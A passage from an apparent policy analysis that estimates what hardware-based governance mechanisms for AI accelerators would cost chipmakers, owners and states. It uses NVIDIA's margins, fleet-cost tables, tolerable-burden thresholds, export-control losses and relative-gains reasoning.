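NVIDIA might be able to pass those costs on to its customers. In the simplest economic model, a seller with a fixed supply already charges the highest price at which it can sell everything, so any added cost comes out of its profit. NVIDIA seems to charge less than that. Kress expected revenue to grow by about 70% in the next fiscal year and said supply was the constraint. A company with more orders than chips can raise its price without losing sales.

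Memory prices provide a test. In August Kress forecast that expensive memory would cut the gross margin from 75% to 71–72% by the quarter ending in January 2027. She expected it to settle at 72–73% once price increases took effect, and NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that she repeated this forecast in November.

Suppose NVIDIA spends $25 to make products it sells for $100. If memory adds $3.50 to the cost, the margin falls from 75% to 71.5%. If NVIDIA then raises the price by $3.50, it again earns $75, which is 72.5% of the new price. The forecast therefore fits a company that passes on the increase dollar for dollar. The match is rough, because newer products also affect the margin and NVIDIA expects memory prices to keep rising. *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*, a note from the analyst firm Futurum Group, says some customers received notice of AI server price increases above 15%.

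NVIDIA could not do the same in China. The US government licensed small sales of the H200 there, but required each chip to be inspected in the United States, where it became subject to a 25% import tariff. In its quarterly filing, NVIDIA (2026) states that it could not pass any of the tariff on to customers. The Chinese government was restricting those purchases and encouraging companies to buy from local competitors.

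How much of the cost NVIDIA can pass on depends on the buyer's alternatives. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts sales to the largest cloud companies at $60.1 billion for the quarter, and several of them are designing their own chips. Smaller clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises spent $47.5 billion and have fewer alternatives. Neither group could avoid the cost by switching chips if a rule covered every accelerator, but a rule covering only American chips would make foreign ones more attractive, and NVIDIA would have to absorb more of the cost.

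A small chipmaker would be in a weaker position. If engineering added $2,000 to the cost of each of its chips but only $40 to each of NVIDIA's, the smaller company could not raise its price by $2,000 and remain competitive. Its investors, or perhaps a government that wanted a domestic supplier, would have to cover the difference.

### The bill for 100,000 accelerators

Slowdowns recur every hour, whereas the owner buys a part once. To compare them, take a fleet of 100,000 accelerators at the working rent of $3 an hour:

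100,000 × 8,760 hours × $3 = $2.63 billion a year

A 3% throughput loss, typical of serving a large model with adapted software, costs $79 million a year. A 12% loss, typical of the better training results, costs $315 million a year. Adding a $100 part to every accelerator has a one-time cost of $10 million.

Rents normally fall as chips age, so the five-year column below assumes that rent and resale value both fall steadily to zero. The fleet then earns $6.57 billion in total, or $65,700 per accelerator. The repair figures use the earlier assumption that 5% of accelerators need a physical repair each year and the enclosure prevents half of those repairs.

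| Cost for 100,000 accelerators | One year at current prices | Five years with falling prices |
|---|---|---|
| $100 part | $10 million | $10 million |
| Middle enclosure design, $800 | $80 million | $80 million |
| High enclosure design, $3,000 | $300 million | $300 million |
| Repairs that an enclosure prevents | $75 million | $190 million |
| 3% throughput loss | $79 million | $197 million |
| 12% throughput loss | $315 million | $788 million |

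The slowdown at which lost throughput costs as much as the hardware is:

break-even throughput loss = hardware cost per accelerator / $65,700

A 0.15% slowdown costs as much as a $100 part, so almost any measurable slowdown would cost more than the part. The break-even slowdown for the middle enclosure is 1.2%, so a 3% slowdown costs more than twice as much as the enclosure's parts.

The high enclosure, by contrast, has a break-even loss of 4.6%, or 7.5% with repair losses included, so it costs more than a 3% slowdown but still less than a 12% slowdown. To make the high design cheaper, an engineer should therefore work first on the enclosure and its repairs if the company only serves models, and on the slowdown if it trains them.

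The result also depends on the rental market. H100 rents rose during 2026 despite the chip's age. If rent stayed at $3 an hour for all five years, a 3% loss would cost $394 million, more than the cost of parts for the high enclosure. At the $5.50 an hour listed for a B200, the same loss would cost $145 million in the first year.

Like the earlier rental losses, these totals are too high if accelerators sit idle. Rented accelerators are not always computing, so some may be idle even though Kress said in August that NVIDIA's chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve".

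### Comparing the bill with a tolerable burden

In a footnote to the flexHEG proposal, Petrie and Aarne make a rough guess at how much extra cost owners would tolerate. They suggest that an increase of 1–2% might be acceptable in typical scenarios, with a limit of 5% if regulation requires the feature and 20% if it has high-level political support.

Those levels refer to spending, so a slowdown has to be converted first. Let c be the added cost of hardware and services as a share of the accelerator's five-year rent, which roughly covers its share of the data centre, and L the throughput loss:

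increase in the cost of a unit of work = (1 + c) / (1 − L) − 1

| Scheme | c | L | Increase in cost | Lowest level that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check with dedicated landmarks | up to 1.0% | about 0 | up to 1.0% | 1–2% |
| Middle enclosure, parts only | 1.2% | 0 | 1.2% | 1–2% |
| Confidential-computing mode, serving | 0 | 3% | 3.1% | 5% |
| Middle enclosure, parts and repairs | 4.1% | 0 | 4.1% | 5% |
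| Confidential-computing mode, training | 0 | 12% | 13.6% | 20% |
| High enclosure, parts and repairs, with training slowdown | 7.5% | 12% | 22.1% | None |

The last row may include some encryption costs twice, since the high enclosure already includes fast encryption hardware. Without that overlap, the scheme might cost less than 20%.

Petrie and Aarne cite no survey or market data for the three levels, and they want people to adopt the technology. Small changes to these guesses would alter the results. For example, if owners would tolerate only 3% under regulation, both schemes in the 5% rows would fail. The table is more useful for ranking the schemes than for deciding which are acceptable.

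Better evidence could come from customers who choose confidential computing. Corvex and Tinfoil sell services based on it, so some customers evidently accept its slowdown, but we can't infer from this how many would do so or at what price. A cloud operator could measure this by offering the same GPU with confidential computing on and off. If customers paid 10% more to rent a confidential GPU that ran 3% slower, their cost per unit of work would be 13.4% higher, well above the 5% level.

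Even that figure would not transfer directly to governance, because a governance feature would mainly reassure people other than the customer, and the customer might not be free to turn it off. On the other hand, customers may undervalue security. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that chip buyers are usually poorly equipped to judge how secure a chip is.

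### Export controls as a comparison

Governments have already imposed large losses on chipmakers for security reasons. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, the market the chip was made for. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It later reported that its revenue that quarter was $44.1 billion and its gross margin fell to 60.8%. The $4.5 billion would pay for $800 of governance parts on each of 5.6 million accelerators.

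The charge was a write-off, so it excludes revenue from chips NVIDIA could no longer sell. BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call*, which includes a machine-generated summary, reports that H20 revenue fell by $4 billion in the following quarter. NVIDIA took a further $0.4 billion charge in the first half of fiscal 2027, when Chinese restrictions left it with H200s that the US had licensed it to sell.

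NVIDIA has since lost nearly all of that market. ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Earnings Report* (2026) says the company has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that NVIDIA expects $130 billion in revenue in the next quarter, without counting any from Chinese data-centre computing.

NVIDIA's losses from export controls show that the US government will accept billions of dollars of damage to an American company, but they are weaker evidence that it would accept a slowdown. NVIDIA's shareholders bore most of the losses. At the company's effective tax rate of 16.5%, each billion dollars of lost profit would have cost governments about $165 million in income tax. The purpose also differs, because export controls are meant to hold back a rival, while a verification agreement would slow American developers as well.

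NVIDIA could also replace the lost customers. Its revenue more than doubled in the six quarters after the H20 charge because buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make. The same loss would do much more harm to a chipmaker that relied on one foreign market.

### Lost sales and liability

The argument that governance costs are minor depends on how profitable each accelerator is. If a location check or an enclosure allows a sale that a government would otherwise forbid, the chipmaker spends at most a few thousand dollars to keep about $22,400 of gross profit. Investors also do not seem to find tracking especially burdensome. The journalist Andrew Moran reported that shares in IREN and Nebius, two cloud operators that might have to use Fleet Intelligence, rose about 9% after NVIDIA announced the requirement, although other news may have caused the rise.

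The opposing case also starts from the profit on each sale, which NVIDIA loses if a feature drives the buyer away. Losing one buyer in 28 would cost NVIDIA as much as adding $800 of parts to every accelerator, and losing one in 224 would cost as much as adding a $100 part.

After US lawmakers proposed mandatory features for NVIDIA's chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. NVIDIA denied that it had any, and says in its August filing that the questions discouraged customers from buying the chip. If NVIDIA is right, suspicion reduced its sales while the proposals were still drafts and before anyone had built a mechanism.

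NVIDIA's account does not establish how many sales it lost for this reason. The Chinese government wanted companies to buy domestic chips anyway, and US controls had already interrupted H20 sales. NVIDIA also has an interest in discouraging mandates. But distrust could plausibly reduce sales, in China and in other countries. Customers headquartered outside the United States provided 38% of NVIDIA's revenue, about $37 billion, in the quarter to July 2026. If distrust drove away 5% of those sales, NVIDIA would lose about $1.8 billion a quarter, nine times the illustrative engineering cost.

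The shortage of chips reduces that danger for now, because an accelerator that one buyer rejects can go to another. When the Commerce Department issued new export controls in November, Kress told investors that performance would remain strong because demand far exceeded supply. If supply caught up, every rejected accelerator could be a lost sale. Slowdowns, by contrast, are most expensive during a shortage, when the owner cannot buy more accelerators to make up the lost work.

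Liability is harder to price. NVIDIA warns that government mandates in chip designs could introduce vulnerabilities and expose it to "significant risk and potential liability". If a flaw let an attacker destroy a million accelerators worth $30,000 each, the damage would be $30 billion. If the chance of that were one in a thousand each year (an invented rate, for illustration), the expected cost would be $30 per accelerator per year. But the losses would all occur at once, so neither the chipmaker nor an insurer could treat them like ordinary warranty claims. A law requiring the feature would also have to settle whether the chipmaker, the licensing authority or the state should pay.

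Selling chips without tracking them carries legal risks too. NVIDIA acknowledges that it could face penalties for export violations that occur without its knowledge. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge* reports that the Commerce Department is cracking down on shipments to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies can use the chips. A location check could help a chipmaker show that it had tried to prevent smuggling, which might reduce its liability.

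### Equal and one-sided burdens

States compete in AI, so each cares about its rival's computing power as well as its own. International-relations scholars call this a concern with relative gains. Let x be a state's own throughput loss, y its rival's loss, and k the weight that the state gives to falling behind:

perceived cost = x + k × (x − y)

Suppose a state cares k times as much about a point of relative position as about a point of its own output. If both states lose 10% of their output, neither falls behind, so each perceives a loss of 10 points whatever the value of k. If one state alone loses 2%, it perceives a loss of 2 × (1 + k) points, which exceeds 10 when k is greater than 4.

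A state could prefer the equal 10% loss even if it did not care about its relative position, because under a mutual agreement it also learns whether its rival is following the rules. If it values that assurance at 12 points, it gains 2 points overall. If only one state accepts monitoring, that state loses 2 points and learns nothing about its rival.

The 2% loss looks small. It would lengthen a 90-day training run by less than two days, and the owner of 100,000 accelerators could make up the lost work by buying about 2,040 more for $61 million, plus the cost of servers and power. A rich state with good access to chips should find this tolerable, but a state under export controls might be unable to buy the extra chips.

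Much of the objection to a one-sided scheme may therefore be more about control than speed. Aarne and Petrie point out that if one bloc designed the other's guarantee processors, it might deliberately build in flaws and exploit them to restrict the processors' use. A state that feared being cut off in a crisis could reject a mechanism even if it caused no slowdown.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could instead make its own guarantee processor. Every device would contain both processors and lock down if their outputs disagreed. Several nested enclosures could protect them. Aarne and Petrie think that going from 5% to 10% overhead for this duplication "would not be fatal to the proposal". On the earlier parts estimates, doubling everything would raise the cost of the middle design from 2.7% to 5.3% of the accelerator's price, which fits their range, and the cost of the high design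 from 10% to 20%. Nested enclosures would probably also make cooling harder.

The same rules can burden some states and companies more than others. A state whose chips lack Blackwell's encryption circuits could lose far more speed, and one that makes few chips would pay more for each. Within a country, companies with unmodified accelerators would have an advantage over companies that had bought the new ones, until the old accelerators were replaced. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an older generation stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch.

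An agreement could compensate for some of these differences by adjusting the number of accelerators each side may use. If one state's chips lost 10% of their throughput and the other's lost 30%, the second state would need about 29% more accelerators to restore the original balance. Both sides would first have to agree on how to measure the losses, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its own.
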